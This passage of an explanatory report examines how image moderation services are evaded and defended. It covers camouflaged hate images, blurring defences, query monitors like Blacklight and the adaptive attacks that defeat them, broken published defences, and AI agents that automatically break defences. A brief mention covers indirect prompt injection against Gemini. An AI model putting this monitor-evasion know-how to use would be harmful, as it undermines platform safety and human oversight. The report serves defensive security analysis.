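Shrinking alone worked even better in another test. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 vision-language models on 112 pictures made with hidden words or objects. Asked directly, the models recognised at most about 5% of the pictures, and even telling the models the answer rarely helped. Shrinking the pictures to thumbnails raised recognition to between 91% and 100%. Changing the brightness or contrast at full size nearly always failed.

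These results show that the models can recognise the hidden content once the distracting detail is gone. Blurring every upload may still not work for a moderation service, because a filter that reveals more hidden hate may also cause more false alarms. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) tested this on a mix of hateful illusions and pictures that hid harmless digits. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless ones passed. A service that flagged everything would score 50%, and single filters without further training reached at most about 60%.

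Their own system creates seven versions of each picture, including blurred, high-contrast and outline versions. It compares them with a library of known symbols and slurs, and learns which versions to rely on for each picture. It reached 93% balanced accuracy. Much of the improvement came from training, since a similar system trained only on the original pictures scored 79.5%. The full system still flagged about 9% of the pictures with harmless digits, and it did worse on kinds of symbols it hadn't been trained on. A moderator can add a new symbol to the library without retraining the system, but only after someone has discovered it.

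Blurring every picture would also make a labeller much less accurate on ordinary images. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Qu and colleagues' combination of blurring and contrast adjustment to three standard sets of questions about ordinary images. The model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 9.5% on one set, from 71% to 24% on another and from 70% to 45.5% on the third.

Giving the model the original picture together with three copies, each blurred and shrunk by a different amount, largely avoided this damage. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within 3 points of the original level, and its accuracy on hidden letters, digits and Chinese characters rose from 13% to 84%. The time per picture increased from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds. This method adds little time compared with purification, but the extra copies nearly triple the input that a customer may have to pay for.

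Filtering at different strengths is necessary because hidden messages vary in size. With the original image and only the most strongly filtered copy, the model read 76% of large characters but 47% of small ones. With the original and only the most lightly filtered copy, it read 15% of large characters and 88% of small ones.

The gains also depend on the model. On characters hidden in realistic scenes, the full method raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 3% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 3.5% to 42%, while people read 99%. Shrinking can even reduce recognition. It fell from 17% to 3% when Chen and Soydaner tried shrinking the same 112 pictures for a small model from one of the families in the *SemVink* test. Their seven versions raised it to 98%, but they counted a picture as recognised if any version produced the right answer, and a real service would have no way to identify the right answer.

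Blurring and shrinking suit only some hidden messages, such as those formed out of scenery, which make up 400 of the 1,700 images that Li and colleagues collected to test moderation. Another 200 contain tiny text, which shrinking would make harder to read. Others use low contrast, messy handwriting or partly covered letters. Adjusting the contrast should help with the low-contrast images, but blurring would probably damage the handwriting and the partly covered letters.

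Filtering also can't fix the commercial moderation services that missed most of Qu and colleagues' messages even without camouflage. The best of the four, Microsoft's newer service, flagged only 22% of the undisguised slurs and 44% of the undisguised hate symbols. A customer would do better to send the filtered copies to a capable vision-language model, at least for pictures that users have reported.

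The researchers did not design any of these test pictures to defeat the filters, so evaders who know about the filters may do better. But these evaders have less freedom than someone making an optimised change, because people must be able to read the message from the coarse pattern when they squint or step back. A version that no blurring or shrinking could reveal would probably be hard for people to read too.

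## Can a vendor detect the attack or the attacker?

Cleaning alters every picture, including the vast majority that nobody has tampered with. A vendor could instead try to flag only the suspicious ones. It can check each image for signs of tampering, which works even on an account's first upload. It can also watch what an account sends over time, because someone searching for an alteration that fools the service behaves differently from an ordinary customer, even if each picture looks normal.

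### Checking each image for tampering

A tamper detector refuses to label any image that it classes as altered. Early detectors did badly, although detecting an alteration sounds easier than working out what the original image showed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes how to get past ten of these detectors.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a labeller that never refuses and is robust at half that distance. A detector is robust at distance ε for a picture if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or refuses.

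The labeller first runs the detector and returns any label it gives. If the detector rejects the picture, the labeller searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. If an attacker has moved the original by at most ε/2, the original is inside the search area, so the search always finds a picture. That picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance.

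This gives a quick test of whether a detector's results are believable. On the standard test with 10 categories, the leading adversarially trained model labels 73.7% of images correctly when each colour value can change by 8 steps. A detector that handled 90% of images correctly at 16 steps would imply a labeller that scored 90% at 8 steps, far above 73.7%. Tramèr compared 14 published detectors with the best labellers of the time, and the results for 12 of them implied a large breakthrough. One implied 75% accuracy under attacks where the best known labeller scored 30%. He attributes most of this to weak testing, since most of the researchers had tried only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

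The proof ignores computing time. Searching every picture within ε/2 would take far too long in practice, so a fast detector could exist even if no fast labeller did. The proof doesn't settle whether this offers much hope, but Tramèr doubts it, because robust labelling with current methods seems to be limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data.

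The proof also requires a measure of distance under which going from one picture to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of a printed patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't meet this condition. The result concerns the worst possible change within a distance, so a detector can still work well against one known trick, as the consistency check for high-dynamic-range photos does.

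Ordinary edits pose a different problem. A program can easily recognise a blurred or grey picture, but plenty of honest users post those too.

### Watching for long runs of similar queries

An attacker who has only black-box access and relies on the service's answers has to learn by trial and error which changes help. Wang, Chang and colleagues calculated that their *GreedyPixel* attack would take 8,192 queries to try every option on a 32 by 32 picture, because raising or lowering the red, green and blue values of each pixel gives eight combinations. They needed far fewer queries in their commercial tests, partly because they used another model to choose which pixels to try first.

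Nearly all the queries in such a search are versions of the same picture. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photos. The paper's monitor, also called Blacklight, looks for this similarity. Comparing a new picture with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes, so the monitor stores and compares short fingerprints of the pictures instead.

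To make a fingerprint, Blacklight rounds the picture's pixel values coarsely, which removes many faint changes. It puts the values in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping segments, about 3,000 for a tiny picture. A one-way function, combined with a secret number, turns each segment into a code, and Blacklight keeps 50 of the codes. A small change to the picture affects only some segments, so two nearly identical pictures share most of their codes. If more than 25 codes match a stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query. A million fingerprints take up about two gigabytes.

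In tests of five attacks on four labelling tasks, the Blacklight monitor detected every attack, usually within seven queries. When it rejected the queries it had flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. It compares queries from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help. An attacker could wait for the monitor to clear its store each day, but the fastest attack would then have taken about three years.

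Real customers send more near-duplicates than a standard test collection contains. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) gave Blacklight 100 sequences of stills from camera footage. Blacklight treated 96 sequences as attacks in one of its two recommended configurations and all 100 in the other. It would probably do the same to a meme that thousands of people repost with small changes.

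### Attackers who know about the monitor

Each rejection also shows the attacker that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this information to adapt six existing attacks so that their queries stayed just different enough to avoid rejection. They tested four monitors, three for images and one for malware. The original attacks mostly failed, but against every monitor at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

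Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The monitors forced attackers to send more queries, but at 2023 prices the extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per picture.

Later monitors look for more than similarity between two pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes the earlier failures to judging each query against a fixed threshold, and instead examines how a whole series of queries fits together. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that its monitor detected six adapted attacks after about three queries on average and reduced their success to zero. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a new attack, with a randomised version designed to get past Blacklight.

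The monitor that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 works in two stages. The first finds groups of similar queries, using some randomness so that an attacker can't easily learn where the limit lies. The second examines the model's scores for those queries. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores follow a trend. Scores for camera stills don't show this trend. On each of two image collections, the monitor caught all 100 attack sequences and flagged none of the 300 innocent ones, which included the camera stills.

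They also tried two adapted attacks on the first stage, using 20 pictures from each collection. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%. The attacks may also have been weak. On the collection of tiny pictures, they also failed every time against Blacklight, whereas Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time with adapted versions of the same two methods. Different configurations may explain part of the gap, but an outside team should repeat the test before a vendor relies on the result.

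Even a perfect query monitor would miss attacks that need few queries or none. The new monitor examines the scores only after at least 15 similar queries. Jia and colleagues prepared their transferred images entirely on other models, and Shen and colleagues made their high-dynamic-range files without querying any of the services they fooled. The ordinary edits that Alecci and colleagues tested need no search, so query monitoring does little against such edits, which most evaders probably use.

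### Rate limits, prices and hidden scores

A vendor can limit how fast all customers send queries without deciding who is suspicious. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the rate limits of three commercial services. The last column shows how long 10,000 queries would take at those limits.

| Service | Limit in 2025 | Time for 10,000 queries |
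| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Azure Face, free | 20 a minute | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Face++, basic commercial plan | about 3 a second | 56 minutes |
| Microsoft Azure Face, paid | 10 a second by default | 17 minutes |
| Amazon Rekognition, image analysis | 25 to 100 a second, depending on region | 2 to 7 minutes |

According to Feng and colleagues, vendors typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries in 2023. A spammer who needed 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 pictures would have paid $10 to $15 per picture, or at least $10,000 in total. OpenAI's moderation service is free, so only its usage limits slow an attacker down.

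Vendors can't tighten these limits much, because honest customers need more capacity than attackers do. A site with 10 million uploads a day sends an average of 116 a second. The limits also don't affect attackers who run their search on someone else's model. Kaznacheev and colleagues used about 10,000 queries to design a printed pattern that confuses face matching, but they sent them to a stand-in model instead of a commercial service.

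Hiding the confidence scores makes each query less informative. If the service returns only "allowed" or "forbidden", an attacker can't see that a change has lowered the score slightly, and has to find the point where the verdict flips. The first attack that relied only on verdicts needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports typical counts of about 330 to 9,700 queries for four later methods tested on a standard model. Hiding scores therefore offers much less protection than it once did.

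If a vendor hid its scores, honest customers would also lose the information they use to set their own thresholds. Google's five ratings are a compromise between exact scores and no scores. Giving suspected attackers random answers is even riskier, because the random answer for an unaltered forbidden picture might be "allowed".

### Account history and identity checks

On a website, getting caught can be a bigger problem for an evader than having to send queries. Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half the queries in existing label-only attacks returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid. On a social media site, each of those queries could count as a violation.

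One study used 200 images to compare an existing attack on a commercial detector of sexual content with a version designed to be flagged less often. The existing attack typically needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The new one needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. Under Meta's published rules at the time, an account with seven violations was restricted from posting for one day. At seven violations per account, the existing attack would use up 25 accounts and the new one 12. Both attacks left visible changes, although people could still tell what the images showed.

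Account history also helps against ordinary edits. Suppose an edit gets 30% of forbidden pictures past the filter, and the site closes an account after seven violations. Each account will get an average of three forbidden pictures through before it closes (7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7). If a rendering mismatch works every time, there are no violations to count, so this rule never closes the account.

Websites are better placed than vendors to track each uploader's failed attempts. A vendor may see all of a site's uploads as coming from one customer, and it can't suspend that customer for sending forbidden pictures, because the customer pays to have them found. An evader can also open an account with the vendor, test pictures there and upload only one that passes, which leaves the website with no failed attempts to count. The website could send the vendor a code for each uploader, but the vendor would still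 have to connect that code with the evader's own account.

Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get, which matters because online attackers commonly control many accounts, as Li, Shan and colleagues note. But every honest user then has to wait for approval and hand over personal documents, which the site must store securely. Some people also have good reasons to post anonymously. A site could limit the burden by asking for identification only after several violations, but an evader could then abandon the account.

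### What a small false alarm rate means at scale

Suppose a site receives 10 million uploads a day, 100 of them camouflaged, and uses a check that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 0.75% of the rest. The check would flag about 75,000 ordinary images a day, so only about one flag in 750 would be correct.

In general, if a site receives N uploads, of which C are camouflaged, and the check catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

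share of flags that are correct = rC ÷ (rC + f(N − C))

When camouflage is this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. If the check caught only half the camouflaged images, the site would miss 50 a day, but the number of false alarms would stay the same.

The high-dynamic-range consistency check raised one false alarm in 134 photos, a rate of 0.75% (95% confidence interval about 0.02% to 4%).

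| False alarm rate | Innocent images flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 2,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.75% | 75,000 | 1 in 750 |
| 4% | 400,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

A few staff could handle the first workload, but not the last. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a vendor would have to test about 30,000 innocent images without one false alarm. Those images should resemble what customers upload, including screenshots, memes and edited photos.

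Sites can also increase the share of flags that are correct by checking only riskier uploads. Suppose 2% of uploads come from new accounts or accounts with earlier violations, and these include 80 of the 100 camouflaged images. Checking only those 200,000 uploads would produce about 1,500 false alarms, and one flag in 20 would be correct. The site would miss the other 20 camouflaged images, and most of the false alarms would affect new users.

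### Adding a second check or a human reviewer

A second check only has to examine the images that the first one flagged. Suppose it catches 95% of camouflaged images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check. The 75,000 false alarms would fall to 750 and 95 of the 100 camouflaged images would remain, so about one flag in nine would be correct.

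Two checks often make the same mistakes, though. If unusual editing causes errors in both, the second might wrongly flag 20% of the innocent images that reach it. That would leave 15,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 160 would be correct. A vendor should therefore measure the second check's false alarm rate on images that the first has already flagged.

The second check can be slow because it handles so few images. The purifier that Lin and colleagues tested would need nearly 500 high-end chips to clean all 10 million uploads, but only about four to clean the flagged ones.

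The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the site responds. Closing an honest user's account would be a serious mistake. If the concern is a rendering mismatch, the site can convert the flagged file to a plain picture and label it again, and most of the 75,000 honest users would lose only some brightness or an animation.

Human reviewers can usually see through camouflage, but their time is limited. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each image, the 75,000 flagged by the first check would take 209 hours, or 26 people working eight-hour shifts. The better of the two second checks would leave 845 images, which one person could review in less than two and a half hours. Reviewers make mistakes too, and someone who sees 750 flagged images for every camouflaged one may start approving them out of habit.

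Alecci and colleagues describe purely manual moderation as costly, slow and hard to apply consistently, and point out that it exposes staff to harmful material. They recommend using a commercial service as one layer among several. Human review fits best as the last layer, after automatic checks have removed most of the harmless images.

Reviewers also need to see the picture as users will see it. On an ordinary screen, a disguised high-dynamic-range photo looks like the same harmless picture that the service labelled. Qu and colleagues' annotators needed a blurred or shrunken copy to spot about a third of the hidden messages they found. Even a careful reviewer could approve these images if they saw only the standard view.

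## Why do published defences keep being broken?

Other researchers found ways past early tamper detectors, DiffPure and the first query monitors after their designers had reported strong results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### From one defence in 2016 to thirteen in 2020

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation, which trains two models. The first learns from ordinary labels and then gives each training picture graded scores, such as 70% cat and 20% dog. The second learns from those scores instead of the labels. This was meant to keep small changes to a picture from having much effect on the answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016) report in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*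 that, in early tests, distillation cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%.

Defensive distillation held up for about eight months. In July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* showed that a slightly modified standard attack could make a distilled model read 96.4% of handwritten digits as a different digit of the attacker's choice. In August, the same two researchers reached 100% with three new attacks.

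*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) concedes that attackers can evade the original method, and explains why it had looked effective. Distillation destroyed the gradient that older attacks followed but didn't reduce the model's errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Researchers next tried detectors, which flag altered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* covers ten of them, from seven papers. Five added no protection against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know it was there. An attack that took this detector into account succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

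Testing became more systematic with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without proof, that their defence resisted an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, performed about as well as their designers had claimed.

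In response to the criticism, researchers began testing their defences against attacks designed specifically for them. Almost no defence papers did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether better testing had led to better defences. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and substantially reduced the claimed protection of every one. They contacted all the designers before publishing. One team didn't reply, and the others agreed that the attacks worked.

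The table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020. In every row, the attack used for the last column could change each colour value by up to 8 steps.

| Defence and year of the outside test | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarser pixel coding plus adversarial training, 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, 2018 | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier, 2018 | 46% | 9% |
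| Many models combined through an error-correcting code, 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Blending in other pictures before labelling, 2020 | 57% | 44% |
| A separate trained detector for each category, 2020 | 55% | 37% |
| Adversarial training alone, 2018 | 46% | 47% |

Some defences with respectable-looking scores did little or no better than adversarial training alone. Blending scored 44%, almost exactly what the underlying model, which was already adversarially trained, scored without it. Pixel coding made the result worse, since adversarial training scored 47% on its own. The coding's designers had trained their model against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

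The researchers don't appear to have picked easy targets. The 2018 team took every defence at the conference that met its criteria, and the 2020 team chose its thirteen in advance and reported all of them. The failure rates are therefore better evidence about the defences that leading conferences were accepting at the time than about what companies had built in private.

### Cases since 2024

Sabre, which cleans a picture before labelling it, was accepted at a leading security conference in 2024. Its designers claimed that it held attack success to 11%, compared with 29% for the best existing defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced this result to a bug in the test code. With the bug fixed, accuracy under attack was 0%. The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each one, reducing accuracy on small photographs to 0%,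 0% and 4%.

The conference's reviewers accepted the Sabre paper despite a warning sign in its published results. Sabre reportedly kept about 93% accuracy when every pixel could move by half the full range from black to white. A change that large can turn any picture into a plain grey square, leaving no way to tell what the picture showed.

Another defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the model. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it kept 62% accuracy on a collection of pictures with 10 categories and 48% on one with 100. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) adapted their attacks to this defence and reduced its accuracy to 11% and 14%, using 100 test pictures from each collection.

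Attackers make mistakes too. An earlier version of that evaluation contained a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size, and one of the defence's own designers found it. The corrected attack still worked, but the error is a good reason to have a second team check claimed breaks as well as defences.

The habit of testing defences with fixed attacks has spread to other fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that it persisted in research on defences meant to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's training pictures, and that simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private data.

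### Testing against the wrong attacks

Nearly all these defences failed because their designers tested them against attacks that weren't designed for them. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the designers later change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and they have to start testing again.

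Testing a defence with an attack labelled adaptive isn't enough, as the thirteen defences of 2020 showed. Some designers reused an attack that had broken an older defence but didn't adapt it to their own. Others stopped the attack too soon. One group of models reportedly kept 48% accuracy, but the same kind of attack, properly tuned and run for long enough, reduced this to 10%. A different attack on the remaining images then reduced accuracy to 0%.

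Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs to find only one way through a defence, while its designer has to show that there isn't one. Designers probably have less motive than attackers to keep looking for weaknesses, because they can publish a defence that they have failed to break.

Breaking a defence often takes little work. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a break that took two and a half hours, counted from the first look at the code, and describes that time as fairly typical. The 2020 and 2024 evaluations needed only patient use of existing techniques.

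*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers designers and reviewers practical guidance on testing defences. Yet Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, still describe robustness tests as inconsistent and unreliable, with mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computing. They built a benchmark that ranks attack programs so that designers can start with a good one. Even a good standard program can't replace an attack fitted to the defence, as the results for "Ensemble everything everywhere" show.

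*Position* (2025) argues that security problems involving large language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than older ones, partly because these models have no single task to protect. A moderation service with a fixed list of categories avoids some of this difficulty because a tester can say what the right answer was.

### The defences that survived

Adversarial training, mathematical certification and randomised smoothing don't depend on hiding the gradient, and according to the 2024 evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", they are the three approaches that have held up against attack.

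Adversarial training includes a strong attack, so its designers had already run one before they reported their results, and they reported that it often worked. Certification and randomised smoothing come with proofs that cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. The proofs don't cover attacks beyond that limit, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites an attack on certified defences too.

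These approaches survived partly because their claims were modest. In 2018 a customer comparing published figures would have chosen the defence with 80% over the one with 46%, and got the worse of the two. An unusually high figure is suspect unless it has been proved or tested by a serious outside attack.

A defence that withstands attacks can still be impractical. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the range of attacks that matter for deployed systems.

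### A small game about who moves last

Even a vendor who tests carefully has a problem with timing. Suppose there are two defences and two attacks. Each defence is good at stopping one of the attacks and bad at stopping the other, with these attack success rates:

| | Vendor uses defence A | Vendor uses defence B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker uses attack A | 10% | 80% |
| Attacker uses attack B | 80% | 10% |

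With the same attacks and defences, the attacker's success rate depends on who commits first. If the vendor does, and the attacker can see its choice, the attacker picks the attack that the defence doesn't match and succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker commits first, the vendor picks the matching defence and holds that rate to 10%.

If neither the attacker nor the defender can see the other's choice, each can do no better than toss a coin. The attack then matches the defence half the time, so the success rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%.

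The vendor is safest choosing between the two defences with a fair coin. If the vendor uses defence A with probability p, attack A succeeds at a rate of 80% − 70% × p and attack B at a rate of 10% + 70% × p. Both rates are 45% when p is one half, and any other p raises one of them. If the vendor uses defence A 70% of the time, for example, attack B succeeds 59% of the time.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines a pair of strategies as stable when neither side has any incentive to change its own. No fixed pair of choices in this game is stable. In the top left cell the attacker would do better to switch, and in the top right cell the vendor would. The only stable pair is the one where both sides choose by coin toss.

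*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) works through a small labelling problem with the same structure. The model's error rate can reach 100% when the attacker responds to a fixed model, falls to 50% when the model responds to a fixed attack, and is 75% when both sides choose at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) adds a practical reason to randomise. Randomising with the right probabilities limits the vendor's worst-case loss however the attacker behaves, so the vendor doesn't have to assume that the attacker plays optimally.

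In evasion, the vendor usually commits first. It puts a model into service, and anyone with an account can then try pictures on it for as long as they like. Designers who publish a defence in full go even further, because they give the attacker the code as well. (With face-cloaking tools the order is reversed, because the altered photos are already online when the vendor updates its model.)

### Does it help that commercial models are hidden?

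The published research may overstate how vulnerable commercial services are, because most of the breaks relied on full access to the model, which outsiders don't have at Amazon or Google. In the game, hiding which defence is in use cuts the attacker's success rate from 80% to 45%, because the attacker has to guess.

As with purification, that advantage shrinks if the attacker can try again. If the vendor makes a new random choice for every upload and the attempts are independent, three attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A vendor can reduce that chance by always treating near-copies of a picture the same way.

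A vendor can also change its defence without telling anyone. Suppose it switches between A and B every 30 days, and attackers take 10 days to notice and change their attack. Attacks then succeed 10% of the time for those 10 days and 80% of the time for the other 20, an average of about 57%. For the vendor, that is better than 80% but worse than the coin toss. Switching beats the coin toss only if attackers take more than half of each period to catch up.

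A defence that fails against an attacker with full access to the model could still be useful against one with less. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things hidden, such as the model's weights, but they argue that a convincing test must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method, and send queries. Commercial vendors often hide the architecture too, so their services may hold up better than such a test would suggest. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines how nine defences fare against adaptive attackers who can't see inside the model.

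The main argument against relying on secrecy is that attacks can transfer from one model to another. Carlini and Wagner prepared pictures on an unprotected model and found that they also fooled a distilled one, so hiding the distilled model wouldn't have protected it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that even the best transfer attacks typically succeeded less than half the time. Such attacks have since become much more effective, as Jia and colleagues' results on commercial models show.

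*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google tests its defences with attacks adapted to each one, to avoid relying on attackers' ignorance. Those defences protect an assistant from instructions hidden in the material it reads, so the results don't apply to image labelling, but the approach would suit a moderation service just as well.

### Making evasion cost more than it earns

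A vendor doesn't have to stop every attack. It only has to make evasion a bad bargain for most of the people who might try it. An attack is worth making when

s × G > c

where s is the chance that the picture gets through, G is what the evader gains if it does, and c is the cost of the attempt. The break-even success rate is therefore c ÷ G. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) builds a fuller game on this idea, in which defending has a cost as well as attacking, and the attacker is indifferent when the attack success rate is exactly at the break-even level.

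A spammer who earned 5 cents from each picture that got through would lose money on an optimised attack costing $1 per picture, even if it never failed. A fraudster who would gain $500 from one false match would break even on the same attack if it worked 0.2% of the time.

Even for spam, the argument fails when the evasion uses ordinary edits. If an edit costs a hundredth of a cent, the spammer also breaks even at a success rate of 0.2%. The most effective edit in the 2026 moderation audit succeeded 30 to 45% of the time, depending on the service. To make such edits unprofitable at these prices, a vendor would have to stop more than 99% of those that now succeed, and adversarial training stops far fewer.

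An attacker pays to find a way past a new defence only once, not for every picture. If an expert charges $200 an hour and takes two and a half hours, the bill is $500. That is 5 cents a picture over 10,000 pictures, which would wipe out the spammer's income, but only a twentieth of a cent over a million. Frequent changes to the defence therefore hurt small operations much more than large ones, provided each change forces attackers to start again.

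### Can AI agents do the work?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. Tramèr and his co-author Carlini later helped to create *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can devise such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures to fool the defence. The defence counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy by more than half.

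The benchmark contains 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises and 51 that are in their original state. Finding those 51 took some effort. The team started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 with suitable defences and available code. Most of the code wouldn't run after a few hours' work, which left 46 papers. (It also suggests that outsiders never get round to checking many published defences.)

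In the March 2025 version, the best single model broke 21% of the real defences. In the final version that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and a combination of agents broke 37%, or about 19 of the 51. The combination also broke 87% of the teaching exercises. In the March tests, one attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, which is far less than two and a half hours of an expert's time would cost.

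The gap between 37% and 87% seems to come more from messy code than from strong defences. In March, no model could attack any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. AI agents have become much better at programming since July 2025, so today's agents would probably score considerably higher. Researchers had already published breaks of some of the defences, and a model might have seen these in training, but giving the March models those papers hardly improved their results.

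More recent work has mostly concerned language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, working without human help, invented attack methods that clearly outperformed more than thirty existing ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested an automated attacker on AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0 to 1% of cases on its first attempt, but in 8 to 19% when it could adapt over 15 rounds. Combining three different attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best one alone. A vendor that tests a moderation service with one attacker and one attempt per picture could similarly badly underestimate how often the service can be evaded.

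Automated defence has made less visible progress, plausibly because defences are harder to score reliably than attacks. A program can score an attack by counting how many altered pictures fool the model, so an agent can keep trying until the count rises. But a good score for a defence may only mean that the attack used to test it was weak. An agent told to maximise accuracy under a fixed attack could easily reinvent gradient masking.

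AI can still help defenders in more modest ways. Carlini gave GPT-4 the advice from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and images from the Sabre paper, and asked what looked wrong. It picked out the impossible 93%. He had chosen the passages and he checked the answers, so this wasn't an independent review, but it took very little effort and caught a problem that the conference's reviewers had missed. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) explores a more ambitious approach, in which both the attack on a query-only service and its defence adapt during the contest. The vendor would then at least not have to settle on a defence first and wait for attackers to respond.

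Vendors have one advantage in automated testing: they can give an agent the full model, the code and unlimited queries before release, whereas an outsider has to work through the public service or a substitute model. If a thorough search costs a few dollars, a vendor could run one before every update. Fixing the flaws it finds is harder, and Sabre's designers tried three times without success.

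## Do patterned clothes and car wraps defeat deployed cameras?

In most published tests, the attacker could set every pixel in an image file, but someone in a patterned shirt controls only the cloth and never sees the resulting picture. Artists and privacy campaigners accept these limits because someone else records the footage.

### Why a printed pattern is weaker than an altered file

A pattern loses much of its fine detail with distance, because the area an object covers in a picture shrinks with the square of its distance from the camera. A shirt front that fills 40,000 pixels at 2 metres fills only 1,600 at 10 metres. The pattern also looks narrower when the wearer turns sideways, and folds break it up. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, evening light shifts the colours they can reproduce, and video compression discards more detail. The wearer usually doesn't know which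 model the camera uses, so the pattern has to rely on transfer, meaning it must fool a model it wasn't designed against.

Designers try to allow for this by testing each pattern under many simulated conditions. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, describe the standard method, expectation over transformation. It looks for the pattern that achieves

max over δ of E over t in T [ L(θ, t(x, δ), y) ]

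L, θ, x and y mean the same as in the formula for adversarial training, δ is the pattern, and each t is one combination of scale, rotation and lighting from a range T. This method raises the average loss over the whole range, whereas an attack on a file only has to raise the loss for one exact picture. The pattern will therefore probably be weaker at any one distance than a pattern made for that distance. It may also fail in conditions the designer left out, such as on a crumpled sleeve. The method suits flat stickers better than faces, which curve and move.

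### Early patterns

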